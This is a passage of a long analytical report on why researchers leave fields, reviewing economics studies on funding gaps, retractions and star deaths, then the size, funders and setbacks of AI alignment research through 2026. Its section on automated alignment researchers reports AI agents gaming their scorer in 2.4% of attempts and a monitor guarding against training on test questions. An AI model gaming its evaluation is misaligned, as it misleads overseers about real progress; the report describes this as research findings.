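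## Who leaves science when funding stops

Most of the people who kept cold fusion going had a pension, a company or a secure post to support them. Few scientists can continue for decades without another grant. Economists have measured how ordinary researchers respond to late grants, sudden budget cuts, retractions and deaths by comparing those affected with similar researchers who were not. Most of this work concerns American life scientists, and it measures the effects of lost money much better than the effects of lost confidence.

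### When a grant arrives late

The standard project grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the R01. When one ends, the head of the laboratory can apply to renew it, but the new money sometimes arrives weeks or months after the old money runs out. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, used these delays to find out where the laboratory's staff went. They studied laboratories with only one R01, because a second could have paid people in the meantime.

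They used a method called difference-in-differences:

1. Take the universities' payment records and list everyone the laboratory was paying before its grant ran out.
2. Divide these people into two groups, according to whether their laboratory had a gap of more than 30 days or continuous funding.
3. Use earnings and tax records to find out whether each person had a job in the United States before and after the grant's end date.
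4. Work out how much each group changed, and subtract the change in the continuously funded group from the change in the interrupted group.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of people not working in the US rises from 4% to 11% in the interrupted laboratories and from 4.5% to 8.5% in the others. The estimated effect of the funding gap is the 7-point rise in the first group minus the 4-point rise in the second, or 3 points. Subtracting removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as students graduating and going home. Because grants end in different years, Tham and colleagues made a separate comparison for each set of end dates and then combined them, a method called stacking.

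The real estimate was also 3 percentage points, an increase of about 40% in the chance of not working in the US. About half of the people behind that increase appear to have left the country for good, and they were 90% less likely to publish in a given year. This suggests that most of them had stopped doing research rather than taken it abroad.

Trainees (graduate students and postdocs) were more likely than the average person in the data to leave US employment after a gap in funding. People who kept working in the US earned about 20% less than their continuously funded peers, and trainees and other non-faculty staff lost more than the professors who ran the laboratories. Haigh describes the same pattern in American universities after the expert-systems bust.

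Funding gaps accounted for only about 5% of cases in which people in the data were not working in the US. The rest would have happened anyway, because many junior researchers leave even in good years.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if no funding had been late. That could be wrong if weaker laboratories are more likely to have their renewals delayed and their staff were already about to leave. The estimates also come from interruptions, in which the funding eventually returned. A laboratory that lost its grant permanently would presumably lose more people, and so would a field that lost its funders.

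### When a whole subject loses money

A late grant affects one laboratory, and its staff can look for work in nearby laboratories. *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, examines sharp, temporary cuts in federal funding for an entire narrow field. The study linked grants to individual researchers at 22 universities, and then to patents, publications and Census Bureau career records. It assigned each researcher to the field they had worked in before the cut, so that anyone who moved to a better-funded subject still counted as affected.

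They use an event study, which follows the same outcomes before and after each cut and compares researchers whose fields lost funding with researchers whose fields did not. If the two groups were already diverging before the cut, the cut probably did not cause the gap between them. The cuts also had to be specific to one field, since a general recession would have affected both groups.

After a cut, researchers published less and started fewer high-technology companies, but they took out more patents. The lost publications tended to be of higher quality. An earlier version of the research, *The Color of Money*, found that researchers with a larger share of federal funding were more likely to stay in academia and less likely to join an established company. It also found that when the federal share fell, the private share rose. That rise is partly arithmetic, because the shares have to add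 up to one. Companies that pay for research usually want to own some of the results, which would explain the extra patents.

Babina and her co-authors used changes in federal funding for whole fields, which no individual researcher controls. Comparing researchers who had a lot of federal money with those who had little could have been misleading, because people who intend to stay in universities may try harder to get federal grants. Using field-wide changes makes it much more likely that the money changed the careers and not the other way round.

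Many of these researchers redirected their work instead of leaving. Bernard Widrow's group did much the same when it applied its training rule to antennas. However, the cuts were temporary, so researchers could reasonably wait for the money to come back, whereas machine-translation researchers had no such prospect after the ALPAC report.

### When a neighbour's paper is retracted

A retraction can damage a field's reputation without taking away anybody's grant. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) studied more than 1,100 retractions in the life sciences. The retracted papers were published between 1973 and 2007, according to MIT News. For each one, the economists found closely related papers published before the retraction and compared their later citations with those of control papers.

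The citation rate of the related papers showed a lasting drop of 5% to 10%. The drop was modest, but the papers had not changed, and most of their authors had presumably done nothing wrong.

The loss was greater after fraud or misconduct than after an honest mistake. In an earlier version, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2012) also reported that the affected fields produced fewer new articles and received less funding. They thought scientists were probably avoiding these fields to protect their reputations, but could not rule out that scientists had learned that the fields rested on weak foundations.

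The difference between fraud and honest mistakes favours the first explanation, since both kinds of retraction remove a result from the literature. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a reader who learns that one laboratory invented its data may sensibly start to doubt other laboratories in the same area. The figures also count only citations, articles and grants, so we can't tell from them whether anyone left science or merely changed subject.

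### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim using 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research.

They split each scientist's work into small subfields, each made up of one paper from the scientist's last five years and all the papers that a search algorithm rated as similar based on their keywords, titles and abstracts. They matched each subfield that had lost its star to others whose star was still alive. For example, the yeast geneticist Ira Herskowitz published a paper in Science in 1998 and died in 2003. They matched the subfield around that paper to several others, including one around a hepatitis C paper published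 in the same journal and year by Alan Perelson, who was about the same age and had also written a heavily cited article. In all, they compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 that had not.

The table shows the change in activity after a death, relative to the matched subfields. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Authors | Publications | NIH awards |
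|---|---|---|
| Former collaborators | −21% (−29% to −11%) | −23% (−34% to −11%) |
| Everyone else | +9% (+3% to +15%) | +12% (+5% to +19%) |
| All | +5% (−1% to +11%) | +5% (−2% to +12%) |

Collaborators had written only about 11% of the earlier papers in these subfields, so when their output fell sharply and everyone else's rose a little, the total stayed about the same or rose slightly. A historian who had only the totals would have missed how quickly the people doing the work were changing.

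The new authors were mostly outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield. Many were established scientists who brought in ideas from elsewhere, so in this report's terms they were redirecting. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the top 1% for citations rose by 38% (interval 17% to 61%), while the number in the bottom quarter did not detectably change.

Few of the 452 stars had held positions that would have let them keep rivals out. Only three had recently sat on an NIH funding panel, and another three had been journal editors. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders did not want to challenge a star in that star's own subfield. Outside activity rose by 13% in subfields whose star had an above-average number of citations, compared with a statistically uncertain 4% in the others. It also seemed to rise less where the star's collaborators sat on funding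 panels. The economists acknowledge that these comparisons between types of subfield are only correlations.

It is less clear what happened to the collaborators. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* cites earlier research finding that collaborators' overall publication rate falls by 5% to 8% after a star's death. That is much less than the 21% fall inside the star's own subfields, which suggests that many collaborators moved to other topics and kept publishing. The two figures come from different samples, so the comparison is rough. The 2019 data also identify only authors who held American medical-school posts or NIH grants, so a postdoc who lost a mentor and quit academia would not appear in them.

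Outsiders did not rush into perceptron research in the same way after Frank Rosenblatt died in 1971. But his field had already lost its funding and most of its researchers. The stars in this sample had received an average of $16.6 million each from NIH over their careers, so outsiders had much more reason to move into their subjects. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to other sciences, where teams and subfields are organised differently.

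### What it costs to change topic

Researchers thinking of leaving a stalled field have to consider how well they would do in another. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, using 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1985 to 2015.

They measured how far a researcher had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the researcher's earlier ones. If the lists are written as vectors **a** and **b**, with one number for each journal, then

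distance = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The distance is 0 if the researcher cites the same mix of journals as before and 1 if there is no overlap. Someone who used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally has moved by 0.5.

The further researchers moved from their earlier subjects, the fewer citations their new papers received and the less likely those papers were to be among the 5% most cited, according to Nature Asia. Large moves also made papers harder to publish. Hill and colleagues found this penalty across fields and career stages, and concluded that adapting to new subjects is becoming harder.

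People who change topic may differ from people who don't, and some may move because their work is already going badly. The Covid-19 pandemic provided a partial test, because it drew in many researchers who would otherwise have kept their topics. Papers on Covid were cited more than average because so many people wanted information, but the benefit was smaller for researchers whose earlier work was further from the subject.

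An anonymous reviewer raised several other doubts in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025). The benefits of moving may take longer to appear than the drawbacks, and journals' preferences may have changed. The reviewer also questioned using journals as a proxy for fields. When Widrow moved from neural networks to antennas, for example, he would have started citing different journals, but he still used the same training rule, so the formula would have overstated how much he had to learn.

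The penalty may also be a poor guide for someone whose field has stalled, because most researchers in these data who stayed close to their old subject still had readers and funders. A machine-translation specialist who stayed put in 1967 would have been in a field that hardly anyone would fund, so moving could easily have been the better choice despite a large penalty.

Students seem to be penalised less for changing field. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes who were changing discipline were slightly less likely to be admitted. For a move of average size, the chance of admission fell by 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0.2 to 1.4) from a base of 15%. A recommendation from someone in the new field appeared to remove about three quarters of the penalty, but that estimate was too imprecise to be statistically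 significant on the main measure. A penalty this small is unlikely to trap many students in a failing subject, though the figures cover only people who applied, and others may have been deterred from applying.

### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 American science has been going through a much larger shock than any in these studies. Federal agencies terminated many existing grants, some of which courts later restored, and made fewer new ones. NIH issued 12,588 grants in 2025, 22% below the yearly average of 16,099 from 2015 to 2024, according to ITIF's *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025). R01s fell by 24%, and NIH supported fewer early-career researchers than in any similar period since 2016.

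ITIF is a think tank that wants more public spending on research, and its figures count awards, not people. Awards fell partly because NIH began paying for more multi-year grants in full at the start, so the same budget covered fewer of them. But the reason makes no difference to a postdoc whose laboratory has just missed out on a grant. If trainees respond as they did to the funding gaps that Tham and colleagues studied, they will account for most of the departures.

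In a poll by the journal Nature, 75% of respondents were considering leaving the United States. Klein (2026) repeats this figure under the headline *75% of U.S. Researchers Are Thinking About Leaving*. The headline is too strong, because Nature polled its own readers, and the most worried were probably the most likely to answer. Considering a move also does not mean that someone will leave. Klein mentions the mathematician Terence Tao, who has heard from departments in Europe, Australia and China but says he would leave only in the worst case.

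The best available record of actual departures gives a far smaller number than Nature's poll. In the data of Tham and colleagues, a funding gap raised the share of people who permanently left the US by roughly one and a half percentage points (half of the 3-point effect). The poll's respondents may still have been sincere. A gap in one grant is much milder than cuts across many agencies, and at the time of those departures a researcher could usually find another American laboratory with money. Some respondents may also need years to find a post abroad.

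Measuring how much scientists exaggerate would require matching particular people's answers to their later jobs, so the gap between 75% and one and a half points does not measure this. Tax and census records take years to reach researchers, and a good estimate for 2025 and 2026 will probably take just as long. The 1990 survey that asked neural-network researchers how long they planned to stay also did not match their answers to their later jobs.

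### Money, credibility and belief

When an AI field stalled, its researchers usually lost funding, credibility and, in some cases, their own belief that the approach would succeed, all at about the same time.

The funding studies isolate the effect of losing money fairly well. NIH renewed the late R01s, so its reviewers must still have thought the research worth paying for, and a postdoc can't judge from a gap of a few weeks whether the science is sound. The people who left after a gap therefore left mainly because of money. The same is true of people who leave after any funding loss unrelated to the quality of the work, such as the loss of alignment researchers' grants when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

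The retraction study comes closest to isolating the effect of credibility, but it can't fully separate a field's bad reputation from a justified loss of belief in its results, a limitation stated in the paper. The deaths of leading scientists change who dominates a subject, which is different from a loss of credibility. The pivot penalty measures how much researchers lose by changing topics, but doesn't explain why they change.

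The evidence is weakest on whether researchers leave because they lose faith in an approach, and none of these designs isolates that effect. Economists can look up the day a grant ran out, but people lose faith gradually and rarely leave a record of it. Researchers who lose faith are also hard to compare with those who don't, because they may have been less committed or better informed from the start. A better test would require asking researchers about their expectations every year and checking whether those who became pessimistic were more likely to leave while their funding was secure.

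The histories suggest that belief in the field greatly affected whether researchers stayed. Terry Winograd left AI during a boom, and David Hays and Anthony Oettinger gave up on machine translation before the ALPAC committee met.

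## Alignment researchers in 2026: numbers, funders and other jobs open to them

AI alignment is not short of money, and its largest charitable funder expects to commit nearly three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. If alignment researchers came to believe their field had stalled, they would be in a much better position than machine-translation researchers were in 1966. Many could also find well-paid work at the companies whose systems they study.

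### How many there are

The most detailed count, from September 2025, estimated the equivalent of about 600 full-time people in technical AI safety and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same analyst's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. AI safety includes computer security and tests for dangerous abilities as well as alignment, so the number of alignment researchers is lower. *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page that repeats the 2025 totals, gives a growth rate of 21% a year for technical staff, based on a curve fitted to the years since 2010. The rise from 300 to 600 between 2022 and 2025 works out to about 26% a year.

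The analyst searched for safety organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each one worked on safety. Some estimates were too low and others too high. The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley was listed with 10 technical staff, but one of its researchers thought 18 was closer. The Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge was listed with 25 people, although someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant to governing advanced AI. The list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It omits many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without calling it that.

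The figures for AI companies are probably the weakest. The 2025 count gave Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, together about 15% of the technical total. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner seats about 300, so her rough estimate would allow for three times as many people as the count found.

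Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. If technical staff had kept growing at 21% a year, there would have been about 750 by September. LinkedIn reported a 91% rise in demand for AI safety roles over the past year, according to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들* in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. But LinkedIn's category includes jobs in policy and in building safeguards into products, so alignment research may have grown much more slowly.

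### Governments drop the word "safety"

Changes of name make these counts harder, as they did for expert systems. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

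Alignment research continued at the AI Security Institute after the change. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. One backer was CIFAR, which had supported Geoffrey Hinton's neural-network programme. In the 2025 count, the institute had 50 technical staff, more than any other organisation listed.

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still does some of the institute's testing of models for risks such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The department also told it to evaluate foreign AI systems and oppose foreign rules that would burden American companies. This was a bigger change of purpose than the British one.

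Politicians chose both names, so the names are better evidence of what governments wanted to be seen funding than of embarrassment among researchers. MATS, the best-known training programme for alignment researchers, also changed what its initials stand for, from "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" to "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security". The new name fits the programme's current subjects, which include securing computer systems, but it drops "theory", as the AI Security Institute dropped "safety".

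### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest charitable funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The foundation reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone.

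*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) compares the main charitable funders. The table shows the five largest, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |

Many of these figures are guesses. Longview's total for 2026, for example, assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is also higher than the one in the foundation's own post, probably because the bulletin includes grants for policy work.

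With the smaller funders included, Coefficient supplied nearly three quarters of the listed money in 2025. ARPA once supplied about the same share of American AI funding. But the alignment figure leaves out spending by governments and by companies that employ their own researchers, so the field as a whole depends less on Coefficient than the figure suggests. In 2026 Coefficient's share should fall to a little over half, because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are expanding even faster.

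The OpenAI Foundation is not fully independent of the industry. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in March, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The foundation gave away only $7.6 million in 2024 and has promised at least $1 billion in 2026, mostly for other causes. Its "AI resilience" programme includes biological threats and products for young people as well as model safety.

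More money could follow if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects that AI wealth would then add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Stan could not check the modelling behind this projection.

A crash in AI shares could therefore leave charities with less to give, lead companies to cut their safety teams, and reduce the number of other AI jobs open to researchers, all at once. Coefficient's existing money looks safer. Tuna and Moskovitz had about $21 billion between his personal fortune and their foundation, and their stake in Anthropic was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. That estimate is nearly a year old, and a general fall in technology shares would presumably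 reduce the rest of their fortune too.

Long grants would also give researchers some warning before their funding ended. Coefficient has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which had about 10 technical staff in the 2025 count. Redwood studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has $68 million for three years. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The American researchers who worked on one NIH grant at a time had much less protection.

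### How people enter

Fellowships have become the usual way into technical alignment work. MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and $12,000 for computing. Fellows who do well can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and about 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts got it, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

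MATS has grown quickly since summer 2023, when it had 461 applicants and took 60 scholars, according to Longterm Wiki. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, a cohort now has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. In 2026 the programme moved from two cohorts a year to three, so at that size it could train about 360 people a year.

*MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* reports 527 alumni. Of those who finished before 2025, 80% work in AI safety or security, and 10% of alumni have co-founded a safety start-up. The 80% figure may be too high if it relies on MATS's 2025 alumni survey, though it isn't clear whether it does. The survey got 123 responses, and MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer. MATS is also prestigious, so graduates of other programmes may find it harder to get jobs.

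According to an estimate from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year, counting all programmes. Many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Yet if the roughly 620 technical staff counted in 2025 grew by 21%, that would add only about 130 posts. The gap is smaller than it looks, because some fellows attend several programmes and others return to university or join groups that the count missed. Still, many fellows will probably not find permanent alignment jobs even in a good year.

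Organisations too complain of a shortage, in their case of senior people. A group with few experienced researchers can't hire many newcomers, because newcomers need supervision. Coefficient is trying to bring in people who are already established elsewhere. It gave $10 million to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after first speaking to him.

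### What else they could do

Most technical safety researchers study large language models, which AI companies sell, so their skills are also useful in capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI development jobs as those that involve designing, training, fine-tuning, scaling or deploying AI systems. An alignment researcher who fine-tunes a model to make it more honest already does this kind of work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped make ChatGPT good at following instructions, came partly from safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind.

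This is less true of mathematical work on what goals and agents are, usually called agent foundations. The 2025 count included only eight people in active groups devoted to it. They could presumably find jobs as mathematicians or programmers, but they would use less of what they know.

Segye Ilbo found job adverts in which Anthropic offered alignment researchers $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and OpenAI offered $380,000 to $500,000 plus shares for work on reducing severe risks. A MATS stipend works out at $65,000 a year before housing and meals. The company salaries are for safety work, so a researcher at Anthropic may not need to change subject to be well paid. The financial temptation is probably greater for people at charities, universities and government institutes. Coefficient encourages the organisations it funds to raise salaries so that they can compete.

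Alignment researchers can also join new companies. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 new AI laboratories that raised $23 billion in two years. Fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product. Safe Superintelligence, founded by Ilya Sutskever, says it will advance AI's abilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Someone who moved there from an alignment charity might say they had stayed in the field, though a former colleague might disagree and call the new job capabilities research.

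### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems can now do some alignment research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this job to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistakes. For each one, they ran the agents as follows:

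1. Four agents survey the published research.
2. Five others work in parallel, each proposing a way to train a small language model to behave better.
3. A monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scores the result.
5. The agents share their results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

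The score on each benchmark is the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has therefore closed half the gap. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. For example, fractions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of about 0.29 and an ordinary average of 0.37. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the score is zero.

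Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers, whom they asked for ideas on seven of the ten problems. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The humans were at a serious disadvantage because they could not test and improve their ideas, so Chen and colleagues say they do not regard the result as a direct comparison. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is partly due to luck. If 150 methods were equally good and measurement errors had a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would typically be about 5 points above that method's true performance.

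The saving is also hard to judge. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, while the humans received $150 an hour. But running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the GPUs, and eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. The agents try far more methods for that money, and they usually passed the best human idea long before the 48 hours were up.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, but they still drew on human research, since they had all read the published literature first. When Chen and colleagues removed this reading step in a test on one problem, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each version only once. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

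The method works only where a good test already exists. Many of the hardest questions in alignment have no such test, including how to supervise a system whose work people can't check. Chen and colleagues suggest that humans should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find. Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic, which sells Claude, but the division of labour they propose is plausible.

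Using AI agents to run well-defined experiments would probably favour senior researchers, since choosing what to measure takes more judgement than running the experiment. Many newcomers also learn by running such experiments. If agents took over most of them, organisations might hire fewer juniors, and the number of alignment researchers could fall even if no one lost funding or faith in the field.

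## How alignment researchers have responded to setbacks, 2020 to 2026

Alignment researchers have had at least five setbacks since 2020, and none seems to have shrunk the field for long. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Google DeepMind, researchers changed course because they doubted their methods would work. FTX's collapse took away grants. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people left or protested mainly because they distrusted their employers or the race between them. Most people who left and whose next jobs are public kept working on AI safety elsewhere, but people who move between safety jobs are also the easiest to trace.

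### MIRI gives up its main research programme

MIRI, a small non-profit, is one of the oldest organisations working on alignment. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for AI that would make a system's thinking transparent and avoid gradient descent, the gradual correction of errors used to train nearly all modern AI systems. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that this project had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work.

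Soares did not know whether his team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. He abandoned the project partly because it was moving too slowly. He thought alignment researchers had to finish their work before AI became as capable as people.

Some of MIRI's staff left because it was dropping the research that suited them best, some tried to rescue that research, and others started new experiments. A shortage of money does not explain any of this. MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year, mostly from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and although it spent slightly more than $7.4 million, it felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser.

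MIRI did not say how many people left. It also kept most of the research secret, so those who left presumably had little to show a new employer, and outsiders could not judge whether the project deserved more time.

Researchers who had published under their own names are easier to trace. Evan Hubinger, whose work MIRI listed among its highlights for 2020, later joined Anthropic and now leads its alignment science. Buck Shlegeris co-founded Redwood Research. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski stayed at MIRI for several more years to work on agent foundations.

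On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on the web forum LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but his pessimism was real. As *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises the post, he thought humanity was very likely doomed because nobody had a workable plan for alignment. He still wanted people to raise the log odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, then

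log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

On Yudkowsky's scale, raising p from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about 1, and so does raising it from 33% to 50%. This gives a pessimist a reason to keep working. Someone who measures progress in percentage points would hardly notice the first improvement and might stop trying.

The reply objected that Yudkowsky's framing was itself demotivating. Another reader wrote in *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* that Yudkowsky was trying to keep people who see no decent chance of success from giving up alignment research entirely, even when it is still their best option. Nobody seems to have recorded whether Yudkowsky's post drove anyone out or persuaded anyone to stay.

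By January 2024 MIRI had extended its doubts to the whole field. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo (2024) wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI (2024) said it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research from then on. Later that year MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team, and some of the team's members continued the work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky wrote a book calling for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

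MIRI still had about two years of reserves at the end of 2024, so lack of money was again not the obvious cause. Its leaders no longer expected a technical solution in time, but they were still trying to prevent the disaster. Anyone counting alignment researchers would record them as having left, though they would probably say they had only changed methods.

### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund lost its money for reasons unrelated to alignment research. The founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, financed the charitable fund, which opened in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million to AI safety and several other causes by September. When FTX failed in November, the fund's staff resigned together and warned that they probably could not honour many of the grants they had promised.

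The people managing FTX's bankruptcy could also try to recover money that grantees had already received. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, decided to return its $1.25 million because it believed the money belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million, and the bankruptcy managers later went to court for information about the payments. A cautious grantee might therefore have hesitated to hire even with the money in the bank.

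Open Philanthropy invited applications from researchers who had lost FTX grants, and a smaller charity, Nonlinear, offered emergency help. But Open Philanthropy became more selective for a while because more people were competing for less money. This would have affected even applicants who had never dealt with FTX.

Nobody has published a study following the grantees. By the earlier count, technical AI safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, so the loss does not seem to have held back the field for long. But that figure would not include someone who had been living on a small personal grant and took a programming job in January 2023 instead of waiting for another funder.

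Two of the fund's own staff are easy to trace. Avital Balwit went to Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's new Superalignment team.

### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team was to prepare for AI systems far more intelligent than people, partly by building an automated alignment researcher. A separate team, Safety Systems, handled misuse of existing products, as Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* explains.

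OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and the company moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He moved to Anthropic within weeks to continue the same research, so his complaint was about his employer rather than the field.

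The team's results were encouraging, though far from a solution, and gave no obvious reason to quit. In December 2023 it had published an experiment on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor, and when the researchers adjusted the training method, it came close to GPT-3.5.

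Twelve people signed that paper, which provides a list of names from before the break-up.

| What happened next | Authors |
|---|---|
| Moved to Anthropic | Jan Leike, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner |
| Founded Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever |
| Dismissed in April 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov |
| Still publishing from OpenAI in 2025 | Bowen Baker, Leo Gao, Manas Joglekar |

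Jeffrey Wu also left OpenAI in 2024. The remaining two, Yining Chen and Adrien Ecoffet, are harder to place.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, accusing him of leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers. He later started an investment firm, and he is the clearest case on the list of someone who stopped doing alignment research.

People outside this team also left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a critic who had left its governance staff because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly, estimated from outside in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had once worked on the safety of very advanced AI and that about 16 remained. If he was roughly right, OpenAI lost nearly half of these researchers. Several joined Anthropic, so counting only OpenAI's staff would greatly overstate the loss to the field.

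### DeepMind cuts back on sparse autoencoders

In 2025 a Google DeepMind team gave up most of its work on a popular technique without any comparable quarrel. The team studies interpretability, which means working out what goes on inside an AI model. A language model represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to break one of these lists, **x**, into meaningful parts. In its simplest form it computes

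**f** = max(0, W**x** + **b**)

**x̂** = D**f** + **c**

The numbers in **f** are called features. There are usually many more of them than there are numbers in **x**, but training pushes most of them to zero by minimising

|**x** − **x̂**|² + λ × (sum of the features)

The first term rewards reconstructing **x** accurately, and the second rewards using few features. Researchers hoped that each feature would then correspond to a single idea, such as a city or an intention to deceive.

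DeepMind had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, and in 2024 it released more than 400 of them for outsiders to use. The team then tested whether the autoencoders' features helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. It compared classifiers that used these features with a linear probe, which works like a single perceptron unit with the model's activations as its inputs. The probe needs no autoencoder and takes very little compute to train. It detected harmful requests almost perfectly, including kinds that were absent from its training data. The classifiers that used autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar kinds.

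In March 2025 the team published these results and announced that it was making the technique a lower priority. It moved towards other projects, including studying how models change during training and examining models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Most of those who signed the March announcement also signed a December statement of the team's new approach, so they evidently changed projects and kept their jobs. The team did not drop the technique completely, as DeepMind released a new set of autoencoders that same month.

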